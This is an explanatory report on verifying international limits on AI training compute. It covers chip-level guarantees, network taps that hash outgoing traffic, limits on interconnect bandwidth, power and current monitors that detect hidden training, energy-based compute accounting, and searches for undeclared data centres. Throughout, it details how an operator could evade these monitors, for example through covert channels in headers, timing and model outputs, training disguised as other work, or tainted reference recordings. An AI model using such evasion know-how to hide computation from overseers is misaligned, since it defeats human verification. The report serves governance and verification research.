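A firmware update could add new functions to some existing chips. This would be the quickest option, but the manufacturer would have to write and sign the update, and outsiders would have trouble checking how it worked because the chip's design is secret. Another option is to replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Petrie and Aarne favour this because the card already handles that traffic and can encrypt it. Amazon already fits its own network cards in some Nvidia systems, so the swap is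 physically possible. But some data passes directly between chips within a server or rack without going through the card.

A verifier could also leave the chips unchanged and record the traffic around them, as in the design by Cankaya and colleagues that needs no jointly trusted processor. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such external methods can cover every older chip. If these methods can't, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states might have to reveal everything that runs on the chips, or switch them off and let rival inspectors confirm that they have no power. Switching the chips off would be easier to verify, but the owner would lose all the income from running models on them.

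A Chinese manufacturer could build its own keys and secure boot into its chips, but the United States would have as little reason to believe those chips' reports as China has to believe reports from Nvidia's. The flexHEG design suits this case better because its guarantee processor can treat the AI chip as a closed box. In principle, both countries could attach the same jointly inspected processor to Nvidia and Chinese chips, though engineers would have to adapt it to each type.

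China would have to agree to this for its own chips, since American export conditions don't cover them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any state able to make AI chips could gradually leave the system by producing chips without guarantee processors. Ansari cites some assessments that China is generations behind in key equipment and others that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. If China is near parity, inspectors would need access to its chip factories as well as its data centres, and China would presumably demand the same access to TSMC's factories and Nvidia's key records.

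## Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

A verifier that doesn't trust the chips in a data centre can monitor the data passing through its network cables. A model trained in secret is of little use until the model itself or its answers leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a network tap, the Secure Gateway Device, that would fingerprint all the data passing between a data centre and the outside world. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, develops the idea of "digital perimeters" from *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report.

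Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway only in a software simulation, and they say the design still needs testing on real equipment. They intend it for data centres with 100,000 chips or more, and they want operators to be able to add it to existing buildings without changing the chips.

### Following one packet

When a customer asks a model a question, the answer leaves the data centre as a stream of packets. Each packet has a header, with addresses and other delivery details, and content, which is a piece of the answer. The gateway sits just inside the equipment that encrypts traffic for the internet, so it usually receives the content unencrypted. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway records the encrypted version and the operator keeps the keys so that the recording can be decrypted later.

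The gateway first standardises the packet. It overwrites header fields that have no fixed value and keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right customer. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. The later audit covers only content, so an operator that could freely choose header values or timing could use them to send out the results of secret work. No hash would record those messages, even if the verifier had a perfect record of the honest traffic.

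Neither side can choose the replacement values alone, because it could use them to send messages too. Each side's device therefore picks a number and commits to it before either reveals its choice. The two numbers are then combined bit by bit, giving 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, so 0110 and 1011 give 1101. Neither side can predict or steer the result as long as the other picks at random.

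Next, the gateway hashes the content into a 32-byte fingerprint, which stays the same length even if it covers many packets. In an example from the paper, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator has to keep an index of what each hash covers so that it can find the right material later.

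The verifier receives the hash, and the operator keeps the original packets. Months later, the verifier might pick that hash at random. The operator then has to bring the packets, the customer's request and the model's settings to a protected facility. The facility recalculates the hash and re-runs the model to see whether it gives the same answer. If the misreporting rate is 0.1%, 3,200 such challenges have a 96% chance of exposing it.

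In June 2026 Cankaya, the paper's lead author, described a larger system around the gateway in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Under that system, an operator fails the challenge outright if the original is missing or gives a different hash. If the hash matches but the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model, or a machine may have malfunctioned. The two governments would need to agree in advance on how to find out which, because a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement.

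### How each side watches the other's equipment

The verifier relies on the processor that calculates the hashes, so the operator has reason to fear that the processor will also send out secrets. To check for this, the operator places a passive optical splitter on the line to the verifier and receives an identical copy of everything sent. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that the light in one divides between both. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own data and compares them with the copy, which reveals any extra or altered bit.

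A device controlled by the operator then re-sends the hashes on a regular schedule, in case the verifier's processor is signalling through their timing. The verifier has no reason to trust that device, so it uses a second splitter to check that the hashes came through unchanged.

This arrangement lets each government use processors that only it trusts. The parts that both have to trust are simple pieces of glass that do no computing, and Cankaya suggests that inspectors could examine them under a microscope or take them to a laboratory without warning. That would be much easier than looking for back doors in a chip that both governments had to trust.

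Even with the splitters, the verifier could guess what a hash stands for. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and read every answer by looking up the matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing larger groups, such as 100 packets. Unpredictable details in the content, such as exact times, would also prevent the verifier from guessing it.

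### Storage, speed and cost

For their main estimate, Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 H100-class chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second all year. Each token leaves in its own packet, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. The resulting figures are deliberately pessimistic:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | 40 gigabytes per second |
| Originals kept by the operator | 1,260 petabytes per year |
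| Hashes kept by the verifier | 200 petabytes per year |
| Hard drives for the originals | about €22.5 million |

At $40,000 per chip, the cluster would cost about $4 billion, so the drives would add less than 1%. The estimate leaves out the servers, electricity and spare copies that a real archive needs, but also assumes very wasteful formatting. Grouping 150 packets under each hash would cut the verifier's storage from 200 petabytes to about 1.3.

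Hashing the traffic takes little computing power. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about an eighth of a $4,000 programmable chip could hash 410 gigabits per second, more than the 320 gigabits per second of traffic. Their simulation ran at only 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times too slow, but it was written in Python, which is slow for this kind of work. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts making up a comparatively small share.

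The cost also depends on how much other traffic crosses the boundary, such as files, maintenance sessions and software updates. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that an operator would need about $885,000 of parts even with 200,000 chips and 100 times the estimated traffic. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Colossus 1 cost. Nobody has published the real mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre, so the factor of 100 is a safety margin based on judgement.

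At these volumes, 3,200 challenges a year would be unlikely to catch the theft of a model. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If an operator smuggled it out under false records, those records would cover about 1.6 millionths of the year's 1,260 petabytes. The 3,200 challenges would have about a 0.5% chance of hitting one of them, and a 95% chance would take about 1.9 million challenges. Fewer would be needed if the traffic were more compact, because the stolen model would make up a larger share of it. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day, which would be enough but would require a much larger protected facility than 3,200 checks a year would.

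### What gets past the gateway

The gateway records what leaves the building, so it can't directly show what the chips computed, but its records can help account for the chips' capacity. Suppose 100,000 H100s serve a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, 200 million tokens per second take 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or 40% of the chips' peak. If the records show only half as many tokens, the chips could have done another 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. But the operator could say that the token count fell because customers asked fewer questions.

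The design also requires guarded walls and a complete list of cables. An employee could carry out a 2-terabyte model on a pocket-sized disk, and data sent over a single unlisted fibre would bypass the gateway. Cankaya assumes that guards or cameras continuously monitor who enters and what equipment they touch, while the verifier's sensors monitor for suspicious radio signals and sound. The sensors would send the verifier only an alarm. A state that accepted the gateway would therefore also have to accept considerable physical surveillance.

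Model answers are the largest remaining route for hidden messages. A re-run that tolerates small rounding differences lets the operator alter the answers slightly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case these alterations could carry 40 megabits per second out of a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to move the 2-terabyte model in under five days. Exact re-runs would cut that rate to nearly zero, so recent progress in making model outputs repeatable matters a great deal for this design.

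Cankaya estimates that if the parties solved that problem, roughly 100 bits per second might still get through, though nobody has tested this on real traffic. At that rate, sending out the 2-terabyte model would take about 5,000 years, but sending out a megabyte of text, about as much as a long novel, would take less than a day. An operator could therefore train a forbidden model, keep it inside, and send out short results such as a chip design choice or a piece of military advice. Cankaya and colleagues argue that nearly all meaningful output is too large for such a slow channel, but they list small but important results as a subject for further research. This seems to be a serious gap for a compute limit, because training the model breaks the limit even if the model never leaves the data centre.

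The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in. Customers' requests can contain almost anything, so an outsider could hide instructions for secret work in an ordinary-looking question. The verifier would have a hash of the question, but to find the instructions it would have to challenge that question and recognise what it meant.

### Taps between the chips

To see more of the computation, a verifier could put taps on the links inside the cluster. Large training runs need constant communication between chips, so a secret run would be difficult to hide from taps on all the links it used. Cankaya compares the options:

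| Location | What the verifier can check | Cost as share of data centre | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Requests, answers and files going in or out | About 0.01% or less | Needs a sealed building |
| Storage network | Data read, models loaded, checkpoints saved | 0.3–0.5% | High volume of traffic |
| Fibre links between groups of chips | Samples of training updates and intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% | Even higher volume, and no room for delay |
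| Copper links inside racks | The same, within one rack | No estimate | Needs help from equipment makers |

There is too much traffic to store all of it. Baker and colleagues calculate that at 100 gigabytes per second or more, a single tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Taps inside the cluster would therefore have to take random samples, and the operator must not know in advance which moments they will record.

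Samples are also more sensitive than hashes of customer traffic. The operator can't afford to store all the original data, and recreating a sample bit for bit months later may not work. The tap could solve this by keeping the sample itself, but then a device that the verifier relies on would hold pieces of the operator's training data or calculations, and the operator would have to guard the device as closely as the cluster.

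Copper cable is harder to tap because optical splitters don't work on it. A tap would need active electronics in the link or a redesigned network switch, and Cankaya expects either to take at least a year to reach production. Chip makers are also connecting more chips by copper inside a single rack, so optical splitters will miss more of the traffic.

Even fibre taps can miss a large training run if they are too far from the chips. Google connects more than 9,000 of its own AI chips in a single pod, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod. If each chip ran as fast as an H100 at 40% of its peak speed, 9,000 of them would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 320 days without any data crossing a tap placed between pods.

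For inference, the verifier could avoid most of these problems by sealing off smaller groups of chips. In the June working paper, Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred chips, with each group having its own tapped connection to the outside. A model can run entirely within such a group, so its internal traffic never crosses a tap. Training a frontier model takes many groups working together, so the verifier would have to either seal off a much larger area or place taps inside it.

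### Limiting bandwidth

Another option is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate, without reading what they send. In a typical large training run, many copies of the model work on different data and combine their updates after every step. Copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other, so a strict limit on the links between groups would make large-scale training impractically slow but leave inference mostly unaffected.

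Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that when training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, each copy of the model would have to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes of updates per step. A server using the model to answer questions would need only about a megabyte per second. If data transfer were limited to that rate, a single exchange of updates would take more than two weeks, compared with about ten seconds for a whole training step without the limit.

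A test of the idea used two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent an average of about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, 100,000 times more than inference, which averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closest to causing a false alarm, with peaks of 700 kilobytes per second against a limit of 1 megabyte per second.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested DiLoCo, a training method in which servers work separately and combine their updates only occasionally, here every 500 steps. It reduced the data sent between servers from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They conclude that the limit still works against this method. The arithmetic supports this for a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, since the servers would work for less than an hour and a half between exchanges and then wait two weeks. Better methods could shrink the exchanges further, which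 they consider the main threat to the approach.

Honest operators would also run into the limit. A trillion-parameter model would take 23 days to load at 1 megabyte per second, so the operator would need an exception for loading, and the verifier would have to check that nobody used the exception for training. Servers under the limit could generate reinforcement-learning attempts for a secret project as easily as answers for customers, though the operator would have to keep loading the updated model onto them.

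The test was small and relied on monitoring software that ran on the operator's own machines and took a reading every 15 seconds. A hostile operator could tamper with that software, so a treaty would need the limit built into hardware that both sides could check. The approach is attractive because the verifier learns only how much data moved. Petrie and colleagues suggest that operators who could prove their chips were in small clusters with little outside bandwidth might be excused from more detailed checks. Many companies that only serve models might prefer providing that proof to storing every customer's conversation.

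### Prototypes and open problems

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the companies Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototype network taps, and that Amodo has also built a prototype that limits bandwidth at the level of a server tray. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is working on a pilot that combines taps with re-runs on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' method for comparing a model's tokens with those of a trusted copy.

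The gateway's parts have a longer history. The German stock exchange records trading with dozens of similar taps, and some traders there also try to hide what they do. But those traders don't own the building or have the resources of a state. In June, Cankaya noted that nobody had yet built a header-cleaning device with its logic fixed in programmable hardware, which would be harder to hack than one running software. It was also unclear how to power the taps securely, or how one side could reliably raise an alarm if the two sides' processors disagreed.

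Only people trying to cheat can show how well the combination works. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes a site where attackers would try to defeat different sets of verification tools, to find out which survive and at what cost. A lot has to be built first. *Fides*, an open-source software imitation of a packet-hashing tap, cites an Amodo progress report that rated as active only four of the 17 pieces of engineering that taps and re-runs require.

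## Detecting hidden training from a chip's electric current

The current an AI chip draws changes with the kind of work it is doing. An off-chip sensor, such as a probe clamped around a power cable, can record those changes without help from the chip or the operator's software. Baker and colleagues think technicians could add such sensors to existing chips. The operator would still have to let the verifier open its servers, attach the probes and protect them from tampering.

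### Telling training from other work

Each training step ends with an optimiser update, which changes the model's parameters after the forward and backward passes. Inference has no such update. The chip's memory speed probably limits how fast the update runs, so the chip briefly draws noticeably less current.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used such patterns to recognise training on one Nvidia H200. They looped a Rogowski coil, which picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the chip's supply cables. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 other kinds of work, such as sorting numbers. They built a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97%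 of the time on models it had not learned from.

The equipment may not need to be very sophisticated. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current about 10 million times a second, but the classifier was still about 95% accurate with 38,000 samples a second.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead logged nine readings from the chip itself every second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop model to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the time windows that contained no training. When they left one type of GPU out of the classifier's examples and tested it on that type, its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. A verifier might therefore not have to study each new chip before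 detecting training on it, though all nine types came from the same manufacturer.

These readings, like those from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, pass through software the operator controls, so an operator could replay old readings from a permitted job while the chip trained a model. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the chip protects and signs its readings, which raises the same problems as attestation. The probe avoids these problems, but the verifier has to install and guard it.

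Both teams also tested training that they had disguised as other work. They trained each classifier on some disguises and tested it on one it had not been trained on. Detection fell to 43% for the hardest disguise in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, and to 48–88% for the hardest in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a second test designed for that disguise, which raised detection to at least 98%. That result is little evidence of how well the test would detect a new disguise. Disguising training also slows it, by 28–69% for the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp measured.

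Rahman and Tajdari detected disguised training more reliably when several chips trained together. They caught at least 99.6% of it on groups of up to eight GPUs, probably because the traffic between chips is another pattern to hide.

### A monitor that learns only permitted work

A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work, and the verifier can't collect examples of disguises that nobody has invented yet. Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors instead get temporary access to the operator's code, so that they know which job is running, and record the chip's activity during permitted work. The inspectors would later check that the chip's activity stayed close to those recordings.

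Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one H200 with a clamp-on probe and 23.4 hours of recordings. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and summarized each with 25 numbers describing how the signal spreads across frequencies and how it rises and falls.

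Kimpson then fitted an isolation forest to the permitted windows alone. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and measures how quickly each window ends up by itself. Unusual windows separate after a few splits and get high scores. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work scored above it.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. Kimpson also ran it continuously over one day of recordings, scoring a new window every second and raising an alarm when three of five successive windows exceeded the threshold. The recordings contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, but an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. The median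 delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for about 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during that time. The chip spent the remaining 28 minutes or so generating answers, without an alarm. That is too short to establish a low rate, and Kimpson calculates that the true rate during answer generation could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. The test day included no declared prompt reading. A busy data centre spends much of its time reading prompts and generating answers, so the rate of one alarm per 8.8 hours may be too optimistic.

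An alarm also shows only that the chip's work differed from what was declared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The operator may have forgotten to declare a maintenance job, for example.

### Why the verifier must control the reference recording

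Kimpson calls the recordings of permitted work the reference. Some of them train the model to recognize permitted work, and the rest set the threshold. The monitor can fail if either set is incomplete or includes recordings of the wrong work.

Inspectors might record the chip's current while it generates answers but forget to record it while the chip is idle. In Kimpson's test of this mistake, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. These false alarms made the monitor useless, but inspectors would have noticed the problem.

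A more dangerous mistake is to use idle recordings to set the threshold but leave them out of the model. The idle windows then look unusual and get high scores, which raises the threshold. In Kimpson's test, it rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. The monitor also raised no alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign that it had failed.

A dishonest operator could cause the same failure by training while the inspectors record. The threshold is set so that 5% of the recorded windows exceed it, so training in about 5% of them is enough to raise it. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to 28 minutes of threshold recordings, the monitor no longer detected the hidden run that most resembled permitted work. Inspectors therefore need access to the code, or another trustworthy check, to be sure what the chip is doing while they record. Kimpson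 made all the recordings honestly, so the experiment does not show how inspectors could get that assurance when the operator is hostile.

The verifier can test the finished monitor by running a known training job. The properly prepared monitor flagged all such training, while the one with the idle mistake flagged only 0.17%, so a single test job would have exposed the mistake. But the monitor with 90 seconds of training in its threshold recordings still flagged more than 99.66% of ordinary training, so it would have passed this test while missing the disguised run. The verifier therefore also needs test jobs that resemble permitted work as closely as a hidden job might.

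The reference recordings also have to cover several days. When Kimpson used only four minutes of recordings from one session, the monitor flagged 29% of answer generation from other days. If a company serves dozens of models and often updates its software, inspectors might have to return to make new recordings, but nobody has measured how often.

### From one chip to 100,000

Kimpson's experiment used a model with 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times smaller than the trillion-parameter model in earlier examples. Nobody has tested the monitor on trillion-parameter models, on whole clusters or on other types of chip. Nor has anyone tested it against an operator who adapts. Kimpson chose the disguises without adjusting them to the monitor, whereas a state could try thousands of variations on its own chips before using one. The margin for error is also small. The threshold was 0.629, the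 lowest-scoring window in the hardest hidden run scored 0.658, and permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68.

False alarms become a problem even if the monitor works equally well on every chip. At one alarm per 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,400 alarms an hour if the alarms were independent. If each alarm took an inspector ten minutes, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times. The telemetry classifier, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%, would wrongly flag about 3,060 chips at any moment in an honest cluster of that size.

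The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and count how many chips have active alarms at once, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. Suppose 0.1% of chips not used for hidden training have false alarms at any moment, the upper end of Kimpson's estimate for idle chips. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would then have about 100 active alarms, and if the false alarms were independent, the count would almost never exceed 150. A hidden run on 1,000 of the chips would raise the count to about 1,100.

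But chips in one building share software, cooling and a power supply, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A software update that changed how every chip generated answers could trigger false alarms on thousands of chips within seconds, and the number of alarms alone would not distinguish the update from hidden training. The agreement could require operators to announce updates in advance and let inspectors make new reference recordings, though the verifier would need some other check until those were ready.

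Monitoring fewer chips would also mean fewer alarms. If a hidden run used 20,000 of the 100,000 chips, 14 probes on randomly chosen chips would have a 96% chance of monitoring at least one chip in the run, and would produce fewer than two false alarms an hour. The operator could defeat this by keeping its hidden work away from chips with visible probes. To prevent that, the verifier could put an identical sealed box on every server and keep secret which boxes were active.

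The boxes could also ease the operator's worries about secrecy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the structure and even the weights of neural networks from physical signals of this kind, so an operator would object to sending raw recordings to a rival. At Kimpson's sampling rate and two bytes per sample, 100,000 probes would also produce about 40 gigabytes of data a second. Both problems would be smaller if each box scored its own recordings and released only an alarm, but the two sides would have to inspect the boxes together.

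### One meter for the whole building

The building's main power supply combines the signals from all the chips. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips calculate and then exchange results in step, roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. Chips that serve different customers fluctuate separately, so their ups and downs partly cancel out. If each chip's power swings by one unit, N synchronised chips produce a swing of N units, while N independent chips produce a typical swing of about √N. For 100,000 chips, the swing is 100,000 units if they are synchronised and about 316 if they are independent.

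*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that finds this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. This minimum rate is about 100,000 times lower than the probe's rate in the single-chip experiment.

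A 1% rate per five-minute window would still give about three false alarms a day at every honest site, because a day has 288 windows. The detector therefore combines the windows. It compares each one with simulated windows from honest facilities and calculates p, the share that score at least as high. It then converts p into a factor:

factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A typical honest window has a p of 0.5 and gives a factor of about 0.7, while a window in the top 1% gives a factor of 5. The detector multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Five windows in a row in the top 1% would be enough, since 5^5 is 3,125, but ordinary windows in between would lower the product. If the windows are independent, an honest facility has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever triggering the alarm, no matter how long the meter runs. The detector raised three alarms in 2,000 simulated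 days of honest work.

The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, disguised training also needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for large models, a run that would normally need 6 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 1.2 × 10^26 and exceed the limit.

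All the power data in this study are simulated, because companies keep measurements of whole facilities secret. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. The detector also responds to any load with a rhythm similar to training's, which includes some non-AI programs and might include inference when a company runs large batches of questions overnight. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm, and an operator may have good reason to install them, since large power swings strain the grid. The verifier would then have to put its meter between the batteries and the chips.

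The meter helps only at a site the verifier already knows about, because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a 10 MW load seen from outside doesn't identify a building as an AI data centre. Even at a known site, detecting training proves a violation only if the agreement forbids all training. If the agreement allows runs below 10^26 FLOP, the meter will often detect permitted training, and the verifier has to find out how much compute each run used.

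### Compute accounting from power

Compute accounting can also start from a power meter. The total energy should equal the energy that the declared jobs needed, plus overhead such as cooling and idle power:

measured energy = declared operations × energy per operation + overhead + energy of any hidden work

Baker and colleagues would pair this sum with re-runs of the declared jobs. If those jobs accounted for only 70% of the total, the operator would have to explain the rest.

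Detection is difficult because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured it on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. An operation in a common 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. An honestly declared job of 10^20 operations could therefore use anything from 110 to 219 megajoules.

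An operator whose declared job used 110 megajoules could use another 109 megajoules for hidden work before the total looked suspicious. The most efficient operations measured used about 0.51 picojoules each, so the extra energy could power about 2.1 × 10^20 hidden operations, twice the declared number. The hidden work is also limited by the time the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues combine the two limits into one figure, the largest amount of hidden work that the energy total can't rule out. They express it as a share of what the chip could do at peak speed over the whole period, in the declared number format. The last column below shows how quickly that much hidden work would reach 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, if the A100 figures applied to them:

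| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't rule out | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 116% | 10 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% | 34 |
| Also that the hidden work costs at least as much energy as a tested AI workload | 7.1% | 163 |
| Also that the chip already had its software and data loaded | 5.9% | 196 |

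The first figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format. It is a worst case that assumes everything favours the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice. In their experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without raising total energy use above what an honest run could use. The true limit for a verifier who knows only the total energy and the number format is therefore between 41% and 116%.

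Re-running the declared work lowers the figure to 34% only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy each operation takes. Without the clock speed, the figure returns to about 100%. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might detect it.

The third row assumes that the cheater is doing useful work. The first two rows include the operations that use the least energy, but these multiply zeros and achieve nothing, so Kimpson and colleagues also measured part of a real language model processing text. Its operations used about five times as much energy. But the team tested only two configurations and doesn't claim that all useful work uses that much.

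At the largest sites, even the most favourable figure leaves room for a large run, since 5.9% of the capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents would be enough for 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. Figures from one chip may also not scale up in this way, because an operator can keep some chips busy with declared work and leave others free. Kimpson and colleagues list the calculation for many chips as an open problem. A meter on a building's power supply would also have wider margins, because its readings include cooling and losses in power conversion.

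## Finding clusters that nobody declared

Power meters, network taps and signed reports work only at sites the verifier already knows about. Inspectors could confirm that every record at a state's 50 declared data centres is accurate and still miss 20,000 H100s in a converted warehouse.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They think known methods are enough for monitored chips and new ones, because each has a crude fallback. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can halt production at a factory they can't track. Hidden clusters have no such fallback. But if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

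### A ledger of chips

A verifier can start the search on paper, with a ledger:

unexplained chips = made or imported − exported − scrapped − declared

Suppose a country has made or imported 6 million AI chips, exported 800,000 and scrapped 200,000. It should have 5 million left, and it declares 5 million. But if the count of 5 million could be off by 2%, the country might still have 100,000 undeclared chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. To rule out 20,000 hidden chips, the verifier would need a count accurate to 0.4%.

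Errors also cause trouble for honest countries. If the ledger shows 60,000 chips missing, they might be in a warehouse, or two customs offices might have recorded the same shipment differently, and the country may be unable to prove either explanation. Scrap is probably the easiest entry to abuse, because a state could report 100,000 chips as destroyed and move them to a hidden data center. A careful verifier would want to check serial numbers and watch the chips being destroyed.

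Actual ledgers have errors much larger than 2%. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

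Smuggling makes the ledger for China especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000, about a quarter of the compute that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two ways to estimate the country's total. One adds up the chips China obtained by every known route, and the other works out how much compute it needs to train and serve its models. A verifier could compare the two and ask about any surplus of chips over estimated need. But the demand estimate can't include a model that nobody outside the project has heard of, and a surplus might be idle chips.

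### Who keeps the records

Each stage of production leaves different records. The chip designer knows how many chips it ordered and sold, and the foundry knows how many it made and what share worked. Memory makers know how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory they shipped. Server builders know the serial numbers of the chips in each machine and where they delivered it.

Comparing these records makes cheating harder. If each chip uses eight memory stacks, a state with 100,000 hidden chips also has to explain where 800,000 stacks went. Small lies can still go undetected. A foundry that makes a million chips and reports that 80% of them work, when 82% do, leaves 20,000 working chips unreported.

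Most of these companies are in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. That helps an American verifier, but China would have to check American clusters using records from companies in the United States and its partners. China is also trying to localise nearly every major segment of chip production, according to Kyle Chan's written testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. If it succeeds, the designer, foundry, memory maker and server builder will all answer to the government under audit, which could have them report false figures that match.

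Verifiers would then need access to the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory couldn't produce frontier chips today, because the plant needed is too large and complex. A secret factory might be able to make simpler chips, which would matter more under a lower compute limit. They expect even that factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

### Satellite images and heat

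If the ledger leaves a gap, a state can search for undeclared clusters with its national technical means, which are the satellites, signals interception and other intelligence it can use without the other side's permission. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) includes satellites, power monitoring and financial intelligence in its list of methods. Koopmanschap and Barten find that such proposals overlap heavily but don't establish how small a cluster each method can find.

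By one estimate, satellites can detect clusters down to roughly 10 megawatts (MW), or 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so seeing one on a building that small gives an analyst reason to look more closely. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container.

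Joshua Clymer's test of an image classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, fits this pattern. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. These results don't show how well it would find a deliberately hidden site.

If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to deal with. They would need other evidence to choose which flagged buildings to investigate further.

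A state could avoid visible cooling towers by putting its chips underwater. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150–200 MW. They conclude that satellites would probably not detect its heat unless the water was shallow and calm. Underwater microphones might do slightly better, but analysts would have trouble telling what was making the noise.

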